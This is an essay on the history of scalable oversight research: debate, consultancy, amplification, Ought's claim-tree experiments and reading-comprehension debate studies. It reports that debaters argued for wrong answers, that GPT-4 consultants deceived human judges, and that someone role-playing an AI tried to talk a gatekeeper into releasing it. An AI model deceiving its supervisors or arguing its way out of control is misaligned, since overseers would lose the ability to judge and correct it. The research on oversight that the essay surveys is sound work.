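# Why scalable oversight research moved from human stand-ins to language-model participants after 2022

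## The roles in an oversight experiment and why people first played them all

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let weaker supervisors correctly judge the work of more capable AI systems. The problem arises from how developers train language models, the AI systems that read and write text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high scores. This works while people can tell good work from bad. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warned that once they cannot, training yields models that sound truthful but may not be. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an everyday example of a rater who cannot tell whether a program will run by reading it.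 Economic policy is a harder case, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) counted among the tasks "beyond human scale". A person might judge a policy by waiting several years for the growth figures, but training a model on such judgements would be very slow.

Oversight methods are hard to test because the situation they are designed for lies partly in the future. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues noted in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that nobody yet had systems that broadly exceed human abilities. Oversight experiments therefore use available people or models as stand-ins for the absent ones. In the early experiments that used ordinary language, people played every role. Since about 2022, language models have played the AI systems, and often the human supervisor as well.

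### Debate, consultancy and amplification

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. Alaska's debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bali's debater replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alaska's debater has no answer to that, Bali wins. The debaters find the consideration that matters, so the judge does not have to list them all. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game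 "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The original rules let both debaters defend the same answer, but experimenters usually assign one debater a correct answer and the other an incorrect one.

Consultancy is debate with one debater removed. The remaining participant, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides whether to accept that answer. In the vacation example, only Bali's advocate speaks, so the judge has to think of the passport unaided. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a baseline for debate and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They wanted a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person faces one expert and cannot tell whether the expert is lying. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to ordinary use, where a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer.

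Amplification means answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, delegating them and combining the answers. A traveller choosing a destination might ask one helper which countries they can enter by February, another which of those are warm then, and a third which flights they can afford, then put the answers together. In Christiano and colleagues' design, the helpers are copies of the AI model being trained. A human expert writes subquestions one at a time, a copy of the model answers each, and after a fixed number of rounds the expert writes a final answer. The model then learns to predict these final answers. At the start it answers at random and the expert does all the work. As it learns to answer simple questions, the expert can use its answers to solve slightly harder ones, so the expert and the copies together remain slightly more capable than the model alone. The design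 relies on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that complex thinking can be done jointly by workers who each see only a small part of the problem. Ought, a research organisation, was testing this with teams of people by 2019.

Each role in these protocols stands for some future party. The debaters represent two equally capable AI systems, and the consultant represents one AI system whose honesty is in doubt. The judge, who gives the verdict, represents a future human supervisor who knows less than the AI systems. The decomposer, who splits a question into subquestions, could represent either the human or the AI side. Christiano and colleagues gave that job to the human expert, but they added that a very sophisticated model might take over even the choice of subquestions, which would move the role to the AI side.

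A human stand-in is a person who plays the part of an AI system. A model stand-in is a language model, usually a weaker one, that plays the human supervisor. Researchers score most of these experiments by judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the known correct answer.

### The case for using people

By the end of 2018 debate and amplification had some theory and some machine experiments behind them, and neither dealt with actual human judgment. The theory of debate replaced the judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. If this judge only checks a single proposed answer $x$, it can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, the class that computer scientists call NP. With debaters who play optimally it can settle

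$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots),$$

that is, whether some opening statement survives every possible reply, given the best rejoinder to each. When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the question, this covers PSPACE, a class that contains NP and, most specialists believe, a good deal more. But $H$ applies its rule without error, and people do not.

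The experiments left people out too. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. A search algorithm played both debaters, who took turns revealing pixels, and a small image classifier played the judge. With six pixels revealed, the judge was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were random and 88.9% accurate when the debaters chose them after committing to their answers. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy computing tasks, such as finding distances in a graph, and used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human decomposer. They acknowledged that their results gave no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

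*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) considers a plan to teach AI systems what people want by asking people many questions. The plan can fail because the systems learn poorly from the answers or because the answers themselves are bad. More data and better algorithms help with the first problem but much less with the second, since people have biases, patchy knowledge and limited time to think. Debate might improve the answers, because a judge can follow an argument that she could not have come up with. It might also make them worse. If a judge accepts statements that flatter a prejudice, debaters will learn to make them. Winning a judge's approval through such systematic errors, instead of through correct answers, is called judge exploitation. Irving and Askell guessed that debate would strengthen a judge's reasoning if her ability was above some threshold and amplify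 her faults if it was below. They called the threshold an intuition and did not know which side of it people fall on, which only experiments with people could establish.

The other premise was that debate in natural language was, they wrote, "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems". Work on debate had therefore kept to synthetic and toy tasks, but problems with human judgment might show up only in realistic discussions of questions that people care about.

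Irving and Askell therefore proposed keeping the human judge and having two people play the AI debaters. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research, where a hidden person operates what looks like a working machine, except that here everyone would know a person was playing the machine. In its announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI said it expected lessons from the human case to transfer to machine learning. Such an experiment should test whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. With debaters picked at random, honesty might win only because most people lie badly, so Irving and Askell wanted debaters to practise against each other and experimenters to keep the ones who won.

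The premise about machines held in 2019 but was bound to become outdated. Irving and Askell allowed for this in their proposal, which was to use people "at least until ML systems can participate" in debates of the complexity that interested them. The premise about people has no such time limit. *AI alignment is a human problem*, which Irving co-wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, still describes the cognitive and social properties of human judgments as "strikingly under-examined".

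Once language models could argue, experiments no longer needed people to play the debaters, but the 2019 argument gave no reason to replace the human judges as well. That change needs a separate justification. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, citing lower cost and faster iteration. The original debate proposal had also allowed for a machine judge to save human time, but that judge was to learn from human verdicts, and researchers could show it and a person the same debate to see how closely they agreed. A weaker language model that is simply prompted to judge has not been trained on the verdicts of the people it replaces.

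Human stand-ins had critics from the start. A commenter in the forum thread *[Link] OpenAI on why we need social scientists* expected advanced AI systems to have a very different profile of abilities from people, so the best debate format for people may not be the best for machines. This is a serious objection because Irving and Askell thought that findings about which debate structure works better were the most likely to carry over to machines. The objection is weaker against negative results. The thread also compares the experiments with Eliezer Yudkowsky's role-plays, in which he played an AI and tried to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. If a human can do that, a more persuasive machine presumably can too. Likewise, a debate format is in doubt if a human liar fools the judge, but when the judge isn't fooled, the reason may just be that the person lies poorly. Irving and Askell worried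 mainly about this second case, in which a method that does not work passes the experiment.

### Nine criteria and a picture of a cat

Much depends on what the debaters argue about. Irving and colleagues built a website for a toy version of debate called the single-pixel game. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. One tells the truth about which animal it shows, and the other lies. They may say anything and draw rectangles on the picture, but the judge sees only the rectangles, on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the picture, which is the only information in the game that must be true.

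Suppose Alice truthfully says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob claims that it is a blade of grass and that a dog is playing on the lawn. Alice answers that a blade of grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob must then make something up about those spots, and the dispute narrows to one pixel, which Alice reveals. Often neither player needs to reveal a pixel, because if Alice states a colour and Bob does not use his pixel to refute her, he has effectively admitted that she is right. When people played the game informally, the honest side usually won.

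Irving and Askell listed nine criteria for a good task and held the game up against them:

1. The experimenters know the true answer, since otherwise they could not tell whether debate had found it. Here they do.
2. The false answer is plausible, and the judge does not know the truth in advance. Someone who sees one or two pixels can believe either story.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. If they did not, direct questions would do as well. Only the debaters see the picture.
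4. A complete proof is too long for the debate. For a picture it would be a huge list of pixels and how they relate, so the debaters have to find the point of disagreement.
5. The judge can check some facts. Two people arguing about a coin toss that only they saw give a judge nothing to work with; the revealed pixel meets this need.
6. There are no "tells", such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to make up a lie. The game fails here. A judge can give each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, and the honest player will rattle them off while the liar struggles. An AI debater might not struggle at all.
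7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically significant results. Pictures at least supply endless questions.
8. Optionally, the task touches a known bias, so that researchers can see whether debate corrects it or feeds it. Cats and dogs have no obvious connection with any.
9. Ideally, the task resembles the work people will want from AI, in science, say, or ethics. This one is nothing like it.

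The game meets the criteria that make an experiment easy to run, but mostly fails those that would make it informative about human weakness, which Irving and Askell wanted to study. It meets the third criterion only through a substitution. Debate is meant for cases with a capability gap, a difference in ability between the judge and the participants being judged. In 2018 AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues used participants who knew more than the judge in place of participants who could think better. Later researchers kept this substitution, usually by giving debaters or consultants a text that the judge cannot read, a set-up known as information asymmetry.

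More realistic tasks create other problems. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference in London, Askell pointed out that it is hard to have both debaters who know far more than the judge and plenty of data, because experts are scarce. She and Irving later added that many experts have practice only in telling the truth. By then, the two had tried a few informal debates between experts.

Language models don't need to be recruited and don't give themselves away by avoiding eye contact, so they ease both the shortage of debaters and the problem of tells. But they are also imperfect liars. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had to require each model debater to keep to a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up saying the same thing in different words.

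### Human-only, mixed and model-only studies

Three kinds of study follow from who fills the roles.

| Role | Future party it represents | Human-only study | Mixed study | Model-only study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposer | Human supervisor, later perhaps an AI system | Person | Person or model | Model |
| Debaters | Two equally capable AI systems | People | Models | Models |
| Consultant or assistant | One AI system of uncertain honesty | Person | Model | Model |
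| Judge | Human supervisor | Person | Person | Model |

One paper can include more than one kind of experiment. Michael and colleagues ran debates and consultancies with people in every role, then ran both again with the language model GPT-4 as debater or consultant and people as judges. Carro and colleagues used the model Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters and collected 507 decisions from human judges and more than 75,000 from model judges.

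Language models replaced people in different roles at different times, so 2022 is an approximate date. Machines filled every role in the 2018 digit experiment, though none of them was a language model. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues used a language model as the assistant but left the final answers to people. Michael and colleagues still recruited from New York University's debate team for their 2023 experiments, and brought in GPT-4 only partway through. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues ran a study with about five million model calls and no person in any role. Carro and colleagues still used human judges in 2026. AISI's agenda still recommends human stand-ins where language models are not yet capable enough to carry out a protocol, and proposes them for a first test of prover-estimator debate, a newer variant.

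## Decomposers: from people with limited context to chains of model calls

Ought tested the factored cognition hypothesis using only people, who split the questions, answered the parts and checked the answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that machine learning systems could not yet reason about open-ended questions, so people would go first and models would gradually take over their jobs.

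In the earliest experiments, participants split up the task. To list the nouns in a sentence, a participant would break the job into easier ones, hand those to other people and assemble the results. In March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of an answer. A participant now had to decide which of two answers to the noun question was better, and could delegate parts of that decision. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. And if an expert or a trained model can already write good answers, there is no need to reproduce that skill by combining many small subtasks. Ought had also found that splitting up any task of interesting complexity required an extremely large tree of subtasks.

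In Ought's main game, a judge had to work out what a music critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters of text. The judge could ask up to six questions of two experts who had the whole review, one honest and the other trying to mislead. Each question started a new game, in which another judge decided which expert's reply to believe. The resulting trees of games also grew large. One ran for more than two months and used 195 assignments by 22 people without reaching a verdict.

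Ought had hoped that good ways of splitting questions would emerge as people played to win, but players mostly found tricks specific to album reviews and the game's rules. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder, defended keeping the experiments small, arguing that the set-up was still changing weekly and more data on a bad set-up would have been wasted. By October 2019, Ought had decided to have its own staff devise the strategies and test them on much shallower trees.

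### Claim trees about film reviews

Ought published its next experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues. An expert, in practice an Ought employee, read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a "root claim" about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or just as sure that it was false, and this opinion served as the correct answer. The same expert then argued for the claim, whether true or false, by building a claim tree, in which a few subclaims supported the root claim and quotes from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

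Each judge saw only part of the tree and never the review itself. One judge might see the root claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another would see one subclaim, with up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and up to 200 of rebuttal, and estimate how likely that subclaim was. The experts therefore played the AI side, including the decomposer, and the judges played a supervisor who can take in very little at once. In debate, the judge usually reads the whole exchange.

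At least four people judged each step of the trees that Ought analysed. Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if the combined estimate was above a chosen threshold, and a tree passed only if all its steps did.

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 with enough judgments, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments on them. Some came from people who saw only the root claim (depth 0) or the root claim with quotes but no subclaims (depth 1), as baselines for the full trees (depth 2). People who saw only the root claim guessed correctly for 20 of the 51 claims, so they could not reliably tell from the claim alone whether it was true.

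| Depth of tree | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, fitted afterwards | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1, fitted afterwards | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2, fitted afterwards | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2, other setting | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2, other setting | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2, other setting | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

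Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted. In the best depth-2 result, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought cared most about precision, so this was a fair result by its own standard. But it chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%, so the 0.69 is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how the method would do on new reviews.

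Accuracy is much lower at more ordinary settings, falling to 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51, and coin tosses for 49 trees would often score seven points above or below 0.5. The fitted setting is also strange because the 1st percentile of seven or eight estimates is nearly the lowest, so one very sceptical judge on one step could cause the whole tree to be rejected. A step with more judges is more likely to have such a judge, and Ought did not hold the number of judgments per step constant.

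Ought also could not tell whether depth 2, with its extra layer of subclaims, outperformed depth 1, even though some depth-2 judges had more text to read.

### Why the judges disagreed

Judges who saw the same step often gave very different estimates. They generally gave higher estimates to true claims, but their average was usually above 50% even for claims that the experts had written to be false. The experts thought these false claims were more obviously false than the judges did. Ought suspected that its instructions were unclear and considered starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

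Ought reviewed each wrong verdict at the 25th-percentile setting and listed nine false claims that had passed, although the published precision implies eight. In nearly all of them, judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing, and the steps were still complicated despite the splitting. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. One expert supported it with quotes in which Ebert calls the characters "kids" and "brats". Ebert meant immature adults, and elsewhere in the review he mentions that one is a college graduate. The second expert could not fit such scattered hints into a short quote and, because rebuttals had to be quotes, could not write that the evidence left the characters' age open.

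Another argument was that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad to see the film's *political statement* reach the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but none linked his excitement to the politics. He was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice the missing link.

Twelve true claims failed. In eight cases, mistakes by the experts who had built the trees contributed substantially, so the people acting as decomposers were a source of error as well as the judges. Six failures, some of them among those eight, pose a bigger problem for factored cognition because the evidence lay in the overall effect of a passage and not in any single sentence. For example, a reviewer can describe a lonely woman's run of bad days in a way that makes clear the film is good, without a sentence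 that praises it. Ought expected larger trees to capture such evidence but did not test this.

The conditions also favored the method. The experts knew what the experiment was for and picked claims that they thought a depth-2 tree could support, and the claims stayed close to the text. Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues listed most of these problems and called the experiment exploratory.

### How errors accumulate

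Even without such disagreement, the weakest-link rule is hard on long arguments. Suppose an argument is valid and the judges accept each of its steps with probability 0.9. If it has four steps and the errors are independent, the probability that all four pass is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66.$$

The method then rejects about a third of valid arguments, even though it gets each step right nine times out of ten. Ought's depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, so on the same assumption of independence, judges who accepted a sound step about 81% of the time would produce a recall of 0.42. Real errors were probably not independent, since a vaguely worded root claim can make several steps hard to judge at once.

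The rule helps against false arguments. If a false argument has three sound steps and one bad step that judges accept 40% of the time, it passes with probability $0.4 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.29$. But the rule raises precision by lowering recall, and recall falls further as the tree grows. Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would one day reliably settle a wider range of claims. With three subclaims under every claim, such a tree has $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$ steps. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, a valid tree of that size would pass about three times in a million. To bring its pass rate back to 66%, judges would have to accept each sound step 99.7% of the time.

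Ought gave each step to several people because a majority vote can correct errors that the judges do not share. If three independent judges are each right with probability 0.9, their majority is right with probability 0.972, and a valid four-step argument passes 89% of the time. But Ought's judges shared a tendency to believe what they read, and adding more judges would not have removed it.

### From film reviews to Elicit

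The January 2020 report ended with plans for deeper trees and longer texts, but nothing came of them. A month later Ought (2020), announcing new donations, still described its work as "mostly with human experts". But in a later forum post Ought said, without giving a reason, that it had wrapped up the evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and had since built Elicit, a tool for forecasters. Evans (2020) had presented the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A reader there, Wei Dai, later asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups and what that implied for factored cognition, but no reply appears under his question.

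Ought is not known to have explained why it ended its experiments with people. Its *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) calls human work "too expensive", but that sentence is about supplying good reasoning to everyone who needs it and does not mention the cost of research. In a comment, Stuhlmüller called Elicit the "natural continuation" of the work with human participants and added that language models had since made it possible to study decomposition without people. That explains the later use of models, but not why Ought stopped in 2019, when it thought that models were not ready.

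The third remark comes from a question-and-answer session that Ought held in August 2022. Asked why Ought was building a product instead of working on safety directly, Stuhlmüller said that choosing the right task for the human experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. People could split up reasoning about essays, exam questions or film reviews, for example. When an experiment failed, Ought could not tell whether the mechanism was at fault or the task was needlessly complicated. The findings "seemed brittle" and unlikely to hold in real use. This is Ought's most informative retrospective comment on the experiments, and it fits the table above. Stuhlmüller gave it as a reason for preferring a product, whose users bring their own tasks, but did not say it was why the experiments had stopped.

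Ought planned to move the decomposer's role in Elicit from people to models. In 2020, users broke forecasts into parts by hand. Ought intended the software to suggest single factors and subquestions first and entire decompositions later, so that the forecaster would eventually only have to accept or reject them. According to Ought's *Elicit* page, the tool had become a research assistant that ran on language models by 2021, and it now operates as an independent public benefit corporation.

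### Models answer the parts

Ought used a language model as the decomposer as early as 2019, while its human experiments were still running. It trained GPT-2, a small model by later standards, to break up questions such as which of the schools that Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system searched Google for each subquestion, combined the results, and correctly answered about 30% of the questions in a standard dataset. In a second project, GPT-2 broke down estimation problems, such as finding the number of cells in an adult frog of a tiny species by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Its steps matched those of the human demonstrators 15% of the time, and only after Ought had put the examples into a rigid format. Ought called both results weak evidence that the approach was promising.

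EleutherAI, a research group, later tested whether decomposition would help the much larger GPT-3 do arithmetic that it could not do in one go. Arithmetic is an easy test of factored cognition because schools teach how to break a long sum into short ones and people agree on whether a step is correct.

OpenAI ran a harder test in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The decomposer was a simple program, rather than a person or a model, that cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised batches of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. Hired labellers wrote sample summaries and compared the model's attempts. Because they could work on one small part at a time, they could help to train the model on books they had not read.

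For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, roughly the average for a summary written by a person, and about 15% received a 5. Many of its summaries read like lists of events. What matters in a long text may not be visible in any one piece of it, and Ought's judges had a similar problem with the paragraph about the lonely woman. Still, the amplification scheme that Christiano and colleagues had tried on toy problems now worked to some extent on whole novels, with people supervising pieces of a job too long for them to check routinely.

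### People write the recipe once

In October 2022 Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a free programming library for building chains of language-model calls (Ought, 2022). Its tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*, uses "recipe" to mean a program that describes how to break down a task. According to the library's documentation, people, a model, or both together can carry out the same recipe, so a setting in the software now determined who or what did the work of a human participant in a factored cognition experiment.

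In Ought's example of such a recipe, a researcher wants to know whether a medical trial was double-blind. The recipe splits this into whether the participants knew which treatment they were getting and whether the researchers knew. The first question leads to whether there was a placebo, and then to whether a given paragraph mentions one. A modest model can answer that last question and point to the relevant words. Anyone who doubts the final answer can follow the chain back to the paragraph.

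Ought argued that a model trained only on final results may learn to produce answers that look right. If the model has to follow steps that people understand, they can inspect those steps. A participant in the 2022 session objected that the small models doing the steps might have bad aims. Ought replied that smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed and that a narrow, well-specified task is easier to test. The same participant worried that many harmless parts could add up to a system that was very effective at the wrong thing. Ought's reply to the first objection does not resolve this one, since the sequence of steps can be wrong even when the model carries out each step correctly.

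In 2023 Ought's researchers described iterated decomposition, their procedure for improving recipes. They ran a recipe on questions with known answers, looked through the record of model calls to find the step that had gone wrong, and then split that step further or gave the model more text to work with. People did the splitting and checking, and the model answered the parts. Compared with less finely divided versions of the same task, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a trial, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about papers on language technology.

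These gains are much larger than any in the film-review experiment, partly because the human decomposer's job had changed. In 2020 an expert built a new tree for every review, and the tree's flaws stayed in the data. An ICE programmer writes one recipe for thousands of documents and can rerun it after every correction, because the model calls retain nothing from the previous attempt. Ought had struggled with memory among its human judges, some of whom saw several steps of one tree. The tasks had also changed. There is usually a definite answer in the paper to whether a trial used a placebo, but there may be none to whether Ebert was glad about a film's politics. Nobody can therefore say how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from easier questions.

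In August 2022, Ought's Stuhlmüller thought language models were "barely capable enough" to replace crowd workers, which limited what researchers could learn from the models.

### Models choose the subquestions

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a model for every step in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. The model split a question into subquestions, answered each one in a separate context where it could not see the original question or its other answers, and then combined the results. Ought had created a similar separation by showing each human judge a single step, but it had to rely on scheduling and on participants admitting that they had seen too much. With a model, researchers can just leave the other text out of the prompt.

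No person or model checked the individual answers. The researchers measured accuracy on four sets of questions with known answers. They also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that the model had really used it, by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and watching whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer whatever its reasoning says, checking the steps tells a supervisor little. Decomposition with separate contexts did much better on the faithfulness tests than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, in which the model writes everything in one go, but it kept only part of the gain in accuracy that step-by-step reasoning brings. The film-review experiment had no comparable result, because its judges' verdicts on the steps determined the outcome by construction.

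A now common way to check a text's accuracy also descends from claim trees. Researchers have a language model split the text into subclaims and compare each with a trusted reference. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) finds that better splitting exposes more discrepancies between the text and the reference, which makes the final score more reliable. The score is usually the percentage of subclaims that have support, so errors don't multiply. One misjudged subclaim in twenty changes the score by five points, whereas the weakest-link rule would fail the whole text. However, a text can still score well when its one false sentence is an important one.

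*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addressed the error-accumulation problem for one kind of task. Language models solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, with 20 discs, and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would be expected to make a mistake after about a thousand moves. The method splits the puzzle into single moves, requests each move several times in separate calls, and accepts an answer once it is far enough ahead in the vote.

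Ought had tried this remedy too. It worked here because, unlike with film reviews, each move in the puzzle has a definite right answer, the way to split the task is obvious, and repeated calls seldom agree on the same mistake. The result removes one general objection to long chains of model calls, that small error rates must ruin them. It provides little evidence about steps where all the voters tend toward the same mistake.

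In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split the task. Their system gives a model a text that may be far too long for it to read at once. The model writes code to search the text, divide it and call itself on the pieces, choosing how to do this for each question. The researchers scored the final answers and reported that the method handled inputs up to a hundred times longer than the model could otherwise take in. They aimed to improve capability and did not test supervision of the intermediate steps. In the original form of amplification, a person chose the subquestions, so human judgment entered at every level. When the model chooses them and only the final answer is scored, the chain of calls may still be available to read, but no human supervises it unless someone adds that step.

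Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), tries to make a model's own decomposition safe to rely on. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. A second, the estimator, estimates each subclaim's probability, and the prover may then challenge those estimates. This is meant to stop a dishonest system from winning with a flawed argument that is too large for an honest opponent to search for the flaw. The mathematical guarantee holds only for stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. In Ought's experiment, a modest shift in the percentile and threshold changed many of the verdicts. A proof cannot show whether arguments about real questions are usually more stable than that. AISI has proposed returning to human participants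 for the first test of the protocol.

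## Debaters: from hired human debaters to language models

Language models replaced human debaters in 2023 and 2024, later than they replaced human decomposers. In the main debate experiments of 2022, people still wrote all the arguments. The change is unusually easy to follow because four studies from 2022 to 2024 drew their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and one wrong answer that had tempted earlier readers. These questions meet most of Irving and Askell's criteria for a good debate task. For example, a story is too long to quote in full, but a judge can rely on short quotations from it.

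### Arguments that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through a freelancing website for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). Each writer read a story, received one of the two answers to a question and wrote up to 500 characters in its favour, with one to three short quotations as evidence. The two sides did not respond to each other. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose the answer they had defended, ten cents if it was correct and fifty cents if it was incorrect, because incorrect answers are harder to defend.

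The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds with each story. Their accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% when they also had the writers' quotations, and 68% to 72% when they had both the quotations and the arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. The quotations helped, but the arguments added nothing. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading.

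Perhaps the arguments needed rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. One question asks what an alien ship that has captured some travellers mainly cares about. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to the ship's masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The rebuttal to the wrong answer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which should be useful to someone who has only skimmed it.

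This time the researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, gave them up to five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. Judges chose the correct answer 72.8% of the time after reading the arguments and 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals. With the quotations but no arguments, they chose correctly 74.8% of the time at both stages. The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the scoring to discourage guessing, judges gave wrong answers 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without. Poor writing is unlikely to explain why the arguments didn't help, since raters who checked a sample gave them more than 7 out of 10 on average.

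In both experiments, the writers stood in for language models that could not yet do the job reliably. Their work was also meant to help create models that could. Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 of the first experiment's arguments as a step towards training models to argue for competing answers.

### The debating team and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues made debates longer and gave judges less information. Judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They could question the debaters after every round, and they decided when the debate ended. Nineteen people took turns debating and judging: 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six of the researchers, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously and then took turns. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including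 up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine.

Judges reported a probability for each answer and tried to maximise the score

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability they gave the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores $-1$. One who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the correct answer scores about $-0.25$, but being 90% sure of the wrong answer after the same number of rounds costs the judge dearly, at about $-3.4$. The rule therefore rewards judges for admitting doubt and for stopping when another round is unlikely to help.

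When people argued, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If judges were equally accurate under both protocols, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. Michael and colleagues estimated the best achievable accuracy at roughly 92.5%, because some of the questions were faulty. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

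The researchers then replaced the human debaters and consultants with GPT-4 but kept human judges. The model received the story, the rules and two sample transcripts of human play. The judges' accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies, so debate no longer had an advantage.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it much lower for engaging with its opponent's points. The average score in its debates was $-1.20$, so a typical judge would have scored better by answering 50% immediately. The average was this low even though judges chose correctly 78% of the time, because the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Human debate, at $-0.89$, was the only one of the four arrangements in which judges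 scored better on average than they would have by answering 50% immediately.

GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, which made consultancy look better than it was. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate, at 74%, when GPT-4 argued for the correct answer. They may have found it easier to spot a clumsy deception than to be sure that an argument was honest.

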